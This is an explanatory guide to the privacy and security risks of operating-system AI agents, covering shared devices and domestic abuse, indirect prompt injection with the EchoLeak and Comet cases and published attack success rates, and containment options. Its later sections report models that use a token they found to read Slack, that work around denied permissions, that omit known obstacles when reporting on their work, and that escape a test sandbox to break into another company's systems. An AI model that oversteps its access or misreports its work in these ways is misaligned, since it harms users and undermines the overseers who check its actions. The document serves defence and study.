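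When an administrator turns on the Windows preview setting for agents, it applies to everyone who uses the device, including other administrators. SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Highlights Security Risks Introduced by New Agentic AI Feature* and Pureinfotech's *How to enable agentic AI features on Windows 11* both confirm that it applies to all users, and Microsoft's description of the preview still includes this rule. Microsoft's Cowork agent, however, has its own switch for automatic actions, which can apply to one account or all accounts.

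Turning on the preview setting allows agents to have accounts and workspaces, but doesn't by itself give them access to anyone's files. In newer preview builds, an agent must by default ask before it reads the user's six personal folders, so a teenager whose father enabled the setting can still refuse the request. In earlier builds, once the setting was on, Windows gave an agent that needed those folders access to all six. The only way to limit this was to turn the setting off, which a standard user would presumably have needed an administrator's help to do.

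Agents can read folders that every account can open, such as the computer's Public folders. Other people on the machine could already read the files there, but if one person leaves a scanned tax form in such a folder, another person's agent may now find it, summarise it and perhaps send it to a cloud model. The consent prompts cover only the six personal folders, so the form's owner may never know. Moving such files somewhere private is the simplest remedy. By default, agents can also use any app that is available to all users, which a household can limit by installing sensitive apps for one person only.

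Microsoft also states as a principle that administrators and other privileged parts of the system "should not have special access to an agent" that belongs to somebody else. This is compatible with the rules above, since the setting controls whether people may have agents and the principle concerns who may access them. But the principle is an aim, and administrators have other powers. On an ordinary Windows PC, they can install software and override the permissions on other people's files. Recall's encryption protects its data from administrators, but an agent that keeps its memory in ordinary files has no such protection. Somebody who fears their computer's administrator shouldn't rely on the principle.

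### An unlocked session that two people share

Many couples and families share one account or leave a laptop unlocked where others can use it. File permissions and per-user encryption then don't protect one person's data from another, because Windows or macOS treats them as the same user. Chung and Badhe note that a secure sign-in doesn't show that an assistant will withhold anything from someone already in the account.

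Someone with access to the device can also read the agent's history, which shows what the owner asked for as well as what the owner has on the device. Next Step's *Considerations of using AI chatbots* warns survivors that an abuser with access to their phone may be able to read a safety plan they worked out with a chatbot.

Recall requires a second sign-in, so a partner who finds the laptop open can't look through months of saved screens unless the last authorisation is still active. Plain-text memories, such as those kept by OpenClaw and ChatGPT's Computer History, can be read without a second sign-in.

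### Someone who knows the PIN, or can demand it

A second sign-in doesn't help if the other person can complete it. Recall accepts a PIN as a fallback, so anyone who knows the PIN may be able to open it. Biometrics are safer in that nobody can guess a fingerprint or watch someone type it, but they don't protect a person whose partner can order them to unlock the device.

Microsoft first defended Recall by saying that a hacker would have to get hold of the device, unlock it and sign in before seeing any screenshots. Eva Galperin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation replied: "I've got some news for Microsoft about how domestic abuse works." Microsoft has since rebuilt Recall's security, but her objection still applies because the new version still lets whoever signs in view the screenshots.

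In a study by Freed and colleagues, 20 of the 89 participants described abusers who had bought and paid for the victim's device, and 27 described abusers who controlled the victim's accounts, often through a shared phone plan. Other abusers guessed passwords or forced victims to disclose them. *Securing Devices & Accounts*, a guide from the US National Network to End Domestic Violence (NNEDV), likewise treats pressure to share passwords and devices as a tactic of control. An off switch is of limited value in such a relationship because, as OSnews points out about Recall, a controlling partner can insist that the feature stay on.

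The blogger Seirdy, in *Vague references to domestic abuse, trafficking ment, Windows Recall*, complains that Recall has no duress protection, which would let a user appear to comply while keeping something hidden, for example by entering a second PIN that opens a harmless view. Freed and colleagues had proposed hidden sign-in methods like this, along with software that tries to tell from behaviour whether the abuser or the victim is using the device. But an abuser who knows about second PINs can demand that one too, and the software has to collect still more data about the user.

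### What abuse services have documented, and what they fear

The documented cases mostly involve ordinary phones, accounts and household devices. Refuge, the UK's largest specialist domestic abuse charity, describes a woman it calls Mina, who left her smartwatch behind when she fled her abuser. He got into the cloud accounts linked to the watch and found her emergency accommodation. A private investigator he hired later found her at her next refuge, and the charity suspects the investigator used technology to locate her. The police told her no crime had taken place because she had "not come to any harm". If an AI agent's memory synced through the same cloud account, an abuser with access to it could learn much more than the person's location.

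Refuge's casework also includes abuse similar to the misuse of agents. Its frontline team reports that abusers covertly use smart assistants, according to NO MORE's *Lessons from the Frontline*. Refuge recorded a 78% rise in referrals for technology-facilitated and economic abuse in the year to March 2026. That figure combines two kinds of abuse and counts requests for help, so it doesn't measure how often an AI system was involved.

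So far, most statements about screen history and AI agents are warnings about possible abuse. They are credible because an abuser would need no new skill or access to do what they describe. Freed and colleagues found abusers using parental-control and friend-finding apps as spyware. They called such apps "dual-use" because their main purpose is legitimate, a description that also fits an operating-system agent well.

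Chayn, a charity that produces guidance for survivors, lists signs that somebody else is using an account. They include messages marked as read that the owner never opened, settings that change without the owner knowing, and a person who mentions conversations the owner hasn't shared with them. Agents make some of these signs less reliable, since an agent that reads mail might mark it as read. Requests in the agent's history that the owner didn't make may be a clearer sign. Another would be a screen history that the owner never turned on, or an exclusion that has disappeared.

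### Employers and parents

Employers have more control over a work laptop than a partner has over a home one, though Microsoft limits what employers can do with Recall. Recall is absent from managed devices by default. The IT department can allow it but can't start saving a worker's screen without the worker's consent, which means less when an employer asks for it.

Companies can watch agents more closely. Microsoft rents out cloud PCs for agents to work on, and its *Security overview* promises companies "compliance visibility across every agent action" on those PCs. In October 2026, Microsoft announced in *Microsoft Execution Containers* that it would soon let IT teams apply policies to agents on workers' own machines and monitor what those agents do.

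Employers have a good reason to monitor agents, which can leak company data or follow a stranger's instructions. But a log of requests to an agent is more personal than a list of opened files, because it records what the worker was trying to do. Such a log is also hard to reconcile with the principle that administrators should have no special access to another person's agent, since an administrator who reads a full record of the agent's actions can learn much of what they would by opening it. A worker who books the Lyon trip on a company laptop should assume that the employer could see the request, and perhaps the clinic appointment that the agent came across.

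For parents, the right amount of access depends on the child's age and on the family. A parent may have good reason to see what a seven-year-old asks an assistant, but a sixteen-year-old may ask it about sex, religion or a parent's drinking. OSnews gives the example of a gay teenager whose controlling parents insist that Recall stay on. If the parents are separated, a tablet that travels between their homes can reveal information about one parent to the other, and an agent on it would make the details easier to find. Freed and colleagues heard of at least ten cases in which abusers gave devices to children they shared with the survivor.

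### Repair staff and the courts

Chung and Badhe include repair technicians among those who may inspect an agent's data, but they argue this without citing any cases. Disk encryption no longer protects the data once the owner gives the shop the password, because the technician then has the same access as a partner who knows the PIN. Diagnostic files and backups may also include the agent's logs. If the device still works well enough, the owner can back it up and erase it before handing it in.

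Courts have already obtained people's conversations with chatbots. *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court* (Waldvogel and De Vynck) reports that a *Washington Post* review found chatbot logs cited in 12 court cases over two years. It adds that the full number is hard to know because lawyers and police don't have to present everything they obtain. In one case, a teenager identified as R.K.C. sued four social media companies, whose lawyers obtained his ChatGPT history, according to TechSpot. It included a question about something his father had said about a settlement. R.K.C.'s own lawyers said the messages had no effect on the outcome.

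The risk is greater for someone in a custody dispute. *For Survivors Using Chatbots, 'Delete' Doesn't Always Mean Deleted* (Torek, 2025), written for NNEDV, describes a court order that made OpenAI keep deleted chats, including those in its "Temporary Chat" mode. Torek warns that an opposing party could use a survivor's questions about restraining orders or shelters to attack the survivor's credibility or fitness as a parent. Lawyer–client privilege is unlikely to protect these chats, because a chatbot is not a lawyer, and US health-privacy law usually won't apply either. An agent's stored context could add mail, screenshots and inferred facts that the survivor never typed.

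Journalists, lawyers and clinicians also have to consider other people's confidential information. A screen history can record contact with a source even when a reporter has tried to keep no record of it. On a lawyer's laptop, one index may combine several clients' papers with the lawyer's personal information, which would make it harder to hand over one part and withhold the rest. Deleting such material after a legal demand arrives may be unlawful, so professionals need to decide beforehand what the agent may record.

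Some of these features are easy to overlook. Wong (2026), of Tech Safety Canada, reminds women's shelter workers that "AI tools" include those built into Word, email and case-management systems, and that these involve third parties the shelter doesn't control. Clinicians and lawyers are probably safest doing confidential work on a separate device or account with no agent on it.

### A protective change can itself be dangerous

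Following the usual security advice to change passwords, remove unknown devices and turn off whatever looks suspicious can endanger someone who lives with an abuser. WomensLaw, which provides legal information to survivors in the US, warns that such changes may alert the abuser that the survivor has discovered the monitoring, and may erase the evidence of it. NNEDV notes that an empty browser history may look suspicious to someone who checks it regularly. A screen history that suddenly stops or has a gap would presumably look suspicious too.

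WomensLaw suggests making a safety plan with a domestic violence advocate and, where it's safe, keeping a log of incidents. A survivor should contact the advocate from a device the abuser can't reach and not ask the agent on the shared device.

| Choice | Whom it helps against | Cost or danger |
|---|---|---|
| Separate accounts with different PINs | Housemates, children and curious relatives | A controlling partner may demand the new PIN, and an administrator may get around it |
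| A friend's phone, a library computer or a cheap second phone for sensitive matters | A partner who can open the main device | Money, and the risk that the partner finds the phone. Some libraries use outside software that sells data about their users |
| Turning off screen history, or deleting part of it | Anyone who can sign in | The change may be noticeable and may destroy evidence |
| Removing old devices from cloud accounts, then changing passwords | A former partner who still has access from a distance | The former partner may notice at once |
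| New devices and new accounts after leaving | A former partner | Expense. An old backup may bring spyware with it, and an old account may let the former partner back in |
| Keeping private tasks off a work laptop | An employer | A second device to buy and carry |

The order of these steps depends on whether the survivor still lives with the abuser. If they do, NNEDV's guide advises first getting regular access to a safer device and a separate email account. Survivors who have left can concentrate on blocking the abuser's access to their accounts. Someone with no reason to fear the people around them can start with separate accounts and turn off any history they don't need.

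Default protections avoid part of this problem because they don't single anybody out. Signal Desktop blocks Recall from capturing chats on every Windows 11 PC unless the user changes the setting (jlund, 2025, *By Default, Signal Doesn't Recall*). An abuser who finds no Signal messages in the history can't tell whether the owner was hiding them. If she had excluded the app herself, he might ask her why. This is a strong argument for dealing with abuse at the design stage. Freed and colleagues called for safety reviews that look for features an abuser would value, and Refuge's *Leading the way* recommends "abuseability" testing of new generative AI tools before their public release.

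## Judge what can go wrong when the agent acts

An agent that can make payments, send messages and delete files can do harm within seconds, either because a stranger has hijacked it or because it has misunderstood its user. These two failures can look the same from outside. *AgentOS* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for an operating system built around agents, points out that once an agent has permission to use files, today's systems can't reliably tell its legitimate actions from malicious ones.

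### How outside text becomes an instruction

Indirect prompt injection exploits the way an agent builds up the text its model reads. Pirch and colleagues describe the loop that agents such as OpenClaw run. The agent's software starts a list of messages with its standing instructions and the user's request. The model reads the list and chooses an action, such as opening the hotel's web page. The software carries out the action and adds the result, here the text of the page, to the end of the list. The model then reads the whole list again and chooses its next action, repeating this until the task is finished.

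The hotel's page is now in the same list as the request to book a room, so the model can mistake an instruction in the page for one from the user. Pirch and colleagues found that all four agents they tested mix trusted and untrusted text like this. The page also stays in the list for the rest of the task, so text that the agent read while comparing hotels can affect what it later writes to Marta. If the agent copies that text into a memory file, the text can affect other tasks too.

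Many of the instructions a model finds in outside content are legitimate, so it can't solve the problem by ignoring them all. The hotel may email guests to ask for their arrival time, and the railway's site may tell customers to enter a loyalty number before they pay. A useful agent follows both instructions. An attacker's instruction can look just as ordinary, so the model has to judge whether following each one would serve the user's request, and sometimes it judges wrongly.

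Microsoft warns that hostile text can be in a document or in part of an app's window. Agents that work in a browser are especially exposed, partly because they read many pages. Anthropic adds that they can take many actions an attacker could exploit, such as filling in forms, clicking buttons and downloading files.

### Private data, strangers' text and a way out

An injection can steal data when an agent has access to private data, reads text that strangers can write, and can send data out. The programmer Simon Willison named this combination the "lethal trifecta" in 2025. The theft fails if any part is missing. An agent that reads mail and hostile web pages but can't send anything can't pass on what it finds. If it can browse and send but has no private data, it has none to leak. And if it reads only files that the user wrote, it never sees a stranger's instructions.

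People can easily give an agent all three without noticing: private data, content from outsiders, and a way to send data out. A mailbox provides the first two, since it holds private data and anyone who knows the address can add to it. An agent can send data out even without permission to send email, because loading a web page or running a search passes information to whoever operates the site. An agent that can read mail and open web pages therefore has all three, even if its user has never let it write to anyone.

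The Lyon trip needs all three parts, but not at the same time. The agent could compare hotels without seeing the user's mail, and look up the conference dates without visiting any website. The danger comes from doing everything in one session, with one list of messages.

### What a signed-in bank tab adds

When the browser is signed in to a bank and the agent has the authority to make payments, text written by an attacker can be enough to make it send them the user's money. The attacker doesn't need to learn anything about the user or find a way to send data out.

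Banks are badly placed to notice a payment made by a hijacked agent. They look for signs of fraud such as an unfamiliar device, an unusual location or a new login, but the agent pays from the user's own computer in a session the user opened. European payment rules require a second check, such as approval in the bank's app, for most online payments, but allow exemptions for small amounts and for payees the customer has marked as trusted.

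The second check also depends on being separate from the agent. A code sent by text message or email gives little protection if the agent can read messages. Approval on a phone that the agent can't control is much better, provided the user reads the amount and the payee first.

One of Microsoft's design principles is that agents should access sensitive information, such as card details, only "in specific, user-authorized contexts", for example on a particular website. Leaving a bank account signed in on a browser the agent controls falls well short of this. The user may have signed in only to check a balance, but the agent can use the same session while it reads pages written by strangers. Signing out of the bank before starting the agent removes this risk with almost no effort.

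### Attacks that researchers disclosed

Researchers have demonstrated such attacks on products already in use. In June 2025 the startup Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant that works across a company's mail, documents and chats. An attacker could email the victim, and if the victim later asked Copilot a question that led it to retrieve that email, Copilot could leak material from the mail and files it had access to. The victim didn't have to open the email or click on anything. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) cites the case as an example of data theft with no user interaction. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers before the disclosure and said it knew of no affected customers.

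Two months later the browser maker Brave disclosed a similar weakness in Comet, the AI company Perplexity's rival browser, which has a built-in agent. The attack required the user to be signed in to their email and to ask Comet to summarise a page on which the attacker had left a comment. In Brave's demonstration, the agent fetched a one-time login code, meant to prove that a person was present, from the user's email and passed it on. This would have let the attacker take over the user's Perplexity account.

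Perplexity's first fix was incomplete. Brave's tests in mid-August suggested that a second fix had worked, but after publishing its findings Brave reported that the problem was still not fully solved. Brave competes with Perplexity, so it had a reason to publicise the flaw, though Perplexity acknowledged the report.

Neither disclosure described a real victim, but they show that the preconditions for an attack can be very ordinary. One was an incoming email and the other was a request for a summary. The fixes closed particular routes without separating instructions from data inside the model, so researchers can expect to find others.

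Such agents have weaknesses besides injection. Pirch and colleagues count more than 100 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities in OpenClaw since its release in November 2025, five of them critical and 41 high-severity.

### How often injection succeeds in 2026 tests

AI companies publish the results of prompt injection tests in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. The percentages can mean different things. A rate per attempt is the share of all attacks that succeed. A rate within 15 attempts is the chance that at least one of 15 attacks on the same scenario succeeds, so it is normally much higher.

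The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives both kinds of results, from OpenAI's own tests and from the security firm Gray Swan. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports the results for the previous generation. VentureBeat covers Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* covers the later Opus 5.

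| Model and date in 2026 | Test | What the rate counts | Attacks that succeeded | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | Agent that operates a screen, no safeguards | One attempt | 17.8% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | The same, no safeguards | Within 200 attempts | 78.6% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | The same, with safeguards | Within 200 attempts | 57.1% | VentureBeat |
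| Claude Opus 5, July | Gray Swan's general injection test | Within 15 attempts | 2.0% | The Decoder |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | OpenAI's automated attacks | Average per attempt | 3.77% | TechRepublic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, September | Gray Swan's set of 1,810 attacks | Within 15 attempts | 27.0% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | OpenAI's automated attacks | Average per attempt | 0.21% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | Gray Swan's set of 1,810 attacks, with safeguards | Within 15 attempts | 8.5% | OpenAI |
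| GPT-6 Sol, October | OpenAI's indirect injection test | Average per attempt | 2.87% | Cross |

Models have become harder to hijack. GPT-6 Astra resists far more attacks than GPT-5.6 Sol on both tests, and Opus 5 withstood every attack in 129 browser scenarios. The Gray Swan figures for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models may come from different sets of attacks, so they don't show which company is ahead. Opus 5 is no longer Anthropic's newest model. The company released Fable and Mythos 5.2 in November, and their system card has a section on injection, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

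The choice of model within one family can matter more than the choice of company. On OpenAI's test, attacks succeed about 14 times as often against GPT-6 Sol as against GPT-6 Astra, and a user may not know which of the two is handling a task. Cross also reports 99.99% resistance for GPT-6 Sol, but that figure is for direct injection, in which the person typing tries to override the developer's instructions, and doesn't measure the risk from hostile web pages.

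The risk also depends on the type of agent. In a restricted coding environment, Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attacks without any safeguards. When the model operated a screen, however, a single attempt succeeded more than one time in six. A good result for a coding tool is therefore weak evidence about the safety of an agent that uses a person's apps.

These rates depend on the attacker. OpenAI reports that its automated attacker, GPT-Red, found a successful attack on the older GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. GPT-Red also helped to train GPT-6 Astra, so OpenAI's 0.21% partly measures how well the model resists an attacker used in its training. If that rate applied to Gray Swan's attacks, at least one of 15 independent attempts would succeed about 3% of the time, but Gray Swan's estimate was 8.5%. Its attacks came from contests earlier in the year, before Astra's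 release, and an attacker who could study Astra and adapt to it might do better still.

A result of zero has the same weakness. Even if Opus 5's 129 browser scenarios were a random sample of everything attackers might try, a true success rate of up to about 2.3% would be consistent with no successes. They aren't a random sample, because attackers look for whatever the testers missed. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a commissioned test of Anthropic's Claude Code in which no attack succeeded, and reports that the researcher Johann Rehberger then succeeded in roughly 60% to 80% of a small number of tries. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that injection may never be fully solved, and nothing published since gives a strong reason to disagree.

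These rates also don't measure a given user's chance of suffering an attack, because most hotel websites don't contain one. As TechRepublic notes, OpenAI's percentages count successful attempts in test environments, where every attempt is hostile.

### How small rates add up

An agent that reads strangers' text every day gives attackers many chances. Suppose each hostile text has a 1% chance of hijacking the agent, and the agent reads 100 of them. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all 100 fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%.

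The 100 counts only hostile items, not every page or email the agent reads. If an agent reads 10,000 items and one in a thousand is hostile, it encounters ten attacks, and the same calculation gives a chance of just under 10%.

The assumption that attack attempts are independent is weak, and we can check it directly against Gray Swan's results for Claude Opus 4.5, an older model from November 2025. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports the measured success rates for very strong attacks. The middle column below shows the rates we would expect if every attempt were independent, calculated from the rate for one attempt.

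| Attempts | Predicted if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% |

The prediction is fairly close for ten attempts but far too high for 100, probably because the attack succeeds early in some scenarios and keeps failing in others however often the attacker tries. In an extreme case, an attack might always work against one user's configuration in 100 and never against the rest. The average success rate would still be 1%, but a user who met the attack 100 times would face a 1% risk, instead of the 63% expected if each attempt were independent.

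Real exposures are linked in other ways, some of which increase the risk. An attacker can practise on their own copy of the agent and send only what worked, so the first hostile email a user receives may be much more dangerous than the average attack in a test. Many people also run the same model with the same safeguards, so text that hijacks one copy will probably hijack others, and a single successful attack could reach many users before the maker responds. The 63% figure shows why a 1% rate shouldn't be dismissed, but it doesn't predict any particular person's risk.

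The way a company counts attempts can change the reported risk just as much. In Anthropic's own browser test, an attacker also had 100 attempts at each scenario, but Anthropic reported the share of all attacks that succeeded. For Opus 4.5, this was 8.0% for the model alone and 1.4% with improved safeguards. The test differed from Gray Swan's, so the results can't be compared directly, but a buyer who saw only the 1.4% would view Opus 4.5 very differently from one who saw only the 63%.

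### Mistakes without an attacker

Even when no attacker is involved, an agent can message the wrong person, attach the wrong file or pay for something the user didn't want. It may confuse two contacts called Marta, or attach last year's invoice instead of this year's when both are in the Downloads folder. An agent told to find a good hotel price may book the cheapest rate even if it is non-refundable.

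Vague requests are particularly risky. Liu and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to "clean up my workspace", which the agent could interpret as permission to permanently delete project files. A traditional operating system rarely deletes an important folder without an explicit command. Liu and colleagues suggest taking frequent snapshots so that the system can undo such actions. Snapshots would restore the files, but they couldn't recall an email the agent had sent.

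OpenAI tested for mistakes of this kind in simulated workplaces with email, messaging, web browsing and sales software. The tasks had unclear instructions, similar-looking items and complicated permissions, but each could be completed safely. OpenAI ran the models with and without a confirmation policy, which is a set of instructions on when to stop and get the user's approval. The policy is on by default for users.

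| Unintended outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol without the policy | GPT-5.6 Sol with it | GPT-6 Astra without the policy | GPT-6 Astra with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised payment or other transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Private data sent out | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

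In three of the four columns, the rate for payments is higher than the overall rate, so the payment rates presumably cover only tasks in which a payment was possible. OpenAI designed the tasks to cause trouble, so these results don't mean that an agent will make an unwanted payment in one of every 23 ordinary bookings. The comparisons between columns are more useful. Without the policy, GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorised transactions more than five times as often as its successor. The policy removed most of that difference but didn't reduce how often GPT-6 Astra sent out private data, perhaps because a model has no reason to stop and ask if it doesn't recognise that a message contains something private.

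Agents also overreach by using access they happen to find. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' past coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra and used a monitor to look for actions that a reasonable user would neither expect nor accept. It flagged 34 tasks, or 0.063%, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one, the user had asked why some notifications were arriving twice. Astra searched a running service's settings, found a secret token and used it to read messages on Slack, a workplace chat system. On a personal computer, an agent might similarly find and use a password in an old text file.

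If the 0.063% rate applied at home, someone who gave an agent ten tasks a day would encounter such an action about twice a year. But OpenAI's engineers aren't typical users, so the rate for household tasks could be higher or lower. In 9.6% of the replayed tasks, Astra's reasoning included the possibility that it was in a test, which leaves some doubt about whether it behaves the same way when it takes a task to be real. When OpenAI excluded those cases, Astra still had less than half as many serious flags as GPT-5.6 Sol.

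### Do errors compound?

In a Chaos Communication Congress talk, Signal's Meredith Whittaker and Udbhav Tiwari warned that one breach could expose a person's whole digital life. They also argue that agents are unreliable because errors compound. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time, and a task succeeds only when every step is right, a ten-step task succeeds about 60% of the time (0.95^10) and a thirty-step task about 21% of the time.

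The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes the agent never fixes a mistake. If the agent still gets 5% of steps wrong but fixes nine out of ten of those errors before they matter, only 0.5% of steps end in a lasting error, and the thirty-step task succeeds 86% of the time.

Recent measurements suggest that agents either repair many of their errors or make far fewer than Whittaker and Tiwari assume. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in November 2026 that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. A time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. A 27-hour task with one important step every five minutes would have 324 steps. An agent that got 95% of them right and repaired nothing would finish fewer than one such task in ten million. To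 finish half, it would need to get about 99.8% of steps right, counting those it repaired.

So the compounding argument is a poor guide to whether current agents can finish long tasks, but it is more reliable for steps that can't be undone. METR's tasks are largely about software, where a failed program often produces an error message and the agent can try again without harm. An agent that writes to the wrong Marta gets no such warning, and it can't take the message back even if it notices the mistake.

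Suppose two of the thirty steps are the payment and the message, and they keep the full 5% error rate while the agent repairs nine out of ten errors in the rest. Success falls from 86% to 78%, and those two steps account for around two-fifths of the failures. An agent's maker can gain more by slowing the agent down there than by making it slightly better at everything else, which is a reason to have the user confirm those two steps.

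### A finished task may not be a safe one

A time horizon measures whether the agent produced the right answer. It doesn't record what the agent read, changed or disclosed on the way. An agent that booked the correct train and hotel and told Marta the correct arrival time, but mentioned the clinic in the same message, would pass any test that looked only at the booking. The measure also doesn't distinguish between kinds of failure in the half of tasks that the agent fails, although an abandoned booking is much less serious than one in the wrong name.

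The persistence that helps an agent finish a task can also be dangerous. In another of OpenAI's tests, models met a barrier during office work, such as a message denying access. GPT-5.6 Sol, at its highest reasoning setting, looked for another way to complete the task despite the restriction in 64% of runs, while GPT-6 Astra did so in 19%. Most of these situations were low-stakes, and OpenAI ran the test without the safeguards that might have stopped the model. Even so, a user who wants an agent to find a way round a broken link would probably object if it did much the same with a refused permission.

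A more capable agent isn't necessarily better at judging what the user wants. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what its user is asking for. This is a commentator's impression, based partly on other users' reactions. OpenAI found in its own tests that the model was similar to GPT-6 Astra on most measures of alignment.

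Those tests did find one change for the worse. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI found both new models more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out obstacles they knew about when reporting on their work. After the Lyon booking, an agent might say that everything is arranged without mentioning that the discount code failed and it paid the full price. The bank statement, the hotel's confirmation and the sent-messages folder are better evidence of what the agent did than its own report.

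## Choose permissions and containment

An agent's report of its own work is unreliable, so the user has to limit what it can do before the task starts. The user decides, in order, whether to enable the agent, which data it gets, where it runs, which actions need approval, and what it may send out. An early choice can make a later one unnecessary. For example, if the agent has no access to the mailbox, the user doesn't need a rule about forwarding mail.

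### Whether to enable it

An agent needs broad access only when a task draws on several apps, and many tasks that seem to need several can be simplified to need fewer. For the Lyon trip, the user could type in the conference dates, paste the discount code and text Marta the arrival time in a minute or two. The agent would still do the slow work of comparing trains and hotels, but without access to the calendar, mail or messages. This would remove three of the ten rows in the threat table: the unrelated mail and appointments, the inference about medical treatment, and the forwarded confirmation.

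On Windows, someone who doesn't use an agent such as Copilot Actions gains nothing by turning on the preview setting, which Microsoft describes as having no AI of its own. For agents that people install themselves, the choice of product also matters, because some agents support containment and others run with all of the user's rights.

### Which data it gets

Containment means that something outside the agent limits which files, apps and network connections it can use. In the Windows agent workspace, for example, the agent runs in a separate Windows session with its own account and desktop, while the user keeps working in theirs. Because Windows treats the agent as a separate user, ordinary file permissions keep it out of most of the user's files. Those permissions would do little to restrain a program running under the user's own account. Permissions the user gives one agent don't carry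 over to another.

The weak point is that the user's choice for each agent covers all six personal folders together and grants both read and write access. Microsoft's stated principle is that an agent's privileges should be "granular, specific and time bound", but a permission this broad, and possibly permanent, meets none of those criteria. Until Microsoft offers a separate permission for each folder, users can choose "Ask every time" and move files such as passport scans and tax papers elsewhere in their profile.

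App connectors can give agents narrower access. In newer Windows preview builds, they run inside the workspace by default, and Windows asks the user before letting an agent use them.

Mac users have less precise control over what an agent can access, because Full Disk Access opens nearly everything at once. In early October 2026, Apple announced extra controls on that permission. It said it was adding them because agents are becoming more capable and autonomous, while some developers use the permission in ways whose consequences users don't fully understand. Apple also noted that an app with this access can compromise the privacy of the people a user writes to (Pogorelec, 2026, *Apple tightens macOS disk access as AI agents become more powerful*). It did not say when the controls would arrive or how they would work.

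The Mac journalist Voorhees accepts the concern about agents but calls the claim that Full Disk Access exists for backup apps "nonsense". Only a handful of the apps Voorhees has given this access make backups. The others include app launchers, a news reader, Apple's image editor Pixelmator Pro and a football game from Apple's subscription service.

Apple's announcement could mean that it will only add steps before a user can grant the permission, or that it will restrict which kinds of app can ask for it. Restricting apps would break many utilities that have nothing to do with AI. Extra steps would be tolerable for developers but may not achieve much, since a person who wants the agent to work will probably complete them. A more useful change would be to offer something between a single folder and the whole disk, such as mail without messages, or access that expires.

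Apple had already made two quieter changes in macOS 27, according to a user quoted in *Golden Gate Application Support Protection*, a post on Tsai's blog. Apple moved the database that records a user's privacy choices to a protected location, so a program with Full Disk Access can no longer edit it to grant itself more permissions. Apple also extended a protection for sandboxed apps' data to a list of other apps it selected. The user noticed this when Terminal could no longer open Firefox's profile folder, which holds browsing data. Terminal could still open the folder of MacPass, a password manager, because MacPass wasn't on the list.

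Apple can apparently update the list remotely, so coverage may improve, but for now a user can't assume a sensitive app is on it. Commenters on the post also complain that they can't opt out, even though Firefox keeps files there that people sometimes need to edit or restore by hand.

### Where it runs

Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC) let developers run an agent, or part of one, inside limits that the operating system enforces. They became generally available on 7 October 2026. The developer or an administrator lists the files and network destinations that a task needs, and MXC translates the list into the controls that the operating system offers. The agent cannot change the list because, as Microsoft puts it in *Microsoft Execution Containers*, "an agent cannot be its own security authority". In Microsoft's example, a coding agent asked to update a website can read the server's configuration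 but not change it, even if the agent decides that changing it is the fastest solution.

The same policy can drive different kinds of isolation:

| Isolation | What separates the agent from the user | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Process | Windows restricts one program's files, connections and use of the screen, inside the user's own session | Generally available |
| Session | The agent has its own account and session | Part of MXC, though Microsoft planned a first version without a desktop. The agent workspace, which has one, is a preview |
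| Micro-virtual machine | The agent runs on a small simulated computer, which the processor's own features help to isolate | Experimental |
| Cloud PC | The agent runs on a different machine, in Microsoft's data centre | Generally available to organisations, with MXC support planned |

Process isolation is the lightest option. Holmwood (2026), in *MXC Internals*, examined the code that Microsoft published in June. By default, Windows gives the contained program an identity with almost no access, then adds only the access that the policy lists. Firewall rules can apply to that identity alone. Windows can also stop the program from reading the clipboard or sending false clicks to other windows, and these limits take effect before the program runs its first instruction.

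Session isolation suits longer jobs that run alongside the user's own work. The agent's account starts without the user's files, settings or stored secrets, so the user's folders have to be shared with it one by one. Sharing can grant too much access. Holmwood found that Microsoft's developers had added an emergency filter to discard requests for whole drives and system folders, because Windows would have extended the permission to everything inside them. They intended the filter to last only until Windows could grant narrower permission.

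Virtual machines protect best against code that tries to break out. According to Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026), the reason for adding them is that language models are getting better at escaping sandboxes. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had exploited a vulnerability to reach the internet during a cybersecurity test, and had then broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pogorelec notes that the test ran without some of the safeguards in OpenAI's products. A small virtual machine may add little overhead. The developers of one MXC option estimate that it needs about a tenth of a second to start and 100 megabytes of memory, according to *Microsoft eXecution Container (MXC)*, a set of notes on the project.

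People disagree about how far to trust the released version of MXC. During the preview, Microsoft warned that "no MXC profiles should be treated as security boundaries currently" and that some policies were too permissive. It removed the warning the day before the stable release. *Microsoft eXecution Container (MXC)* records improvements since the preview, such as enforcement of forbidden folders on Windows, but finds that the isolation itself did not change when Microsoft removed the warning. The notes recommend treating MXC as protection against accidents, but not yet against a determined attacker.

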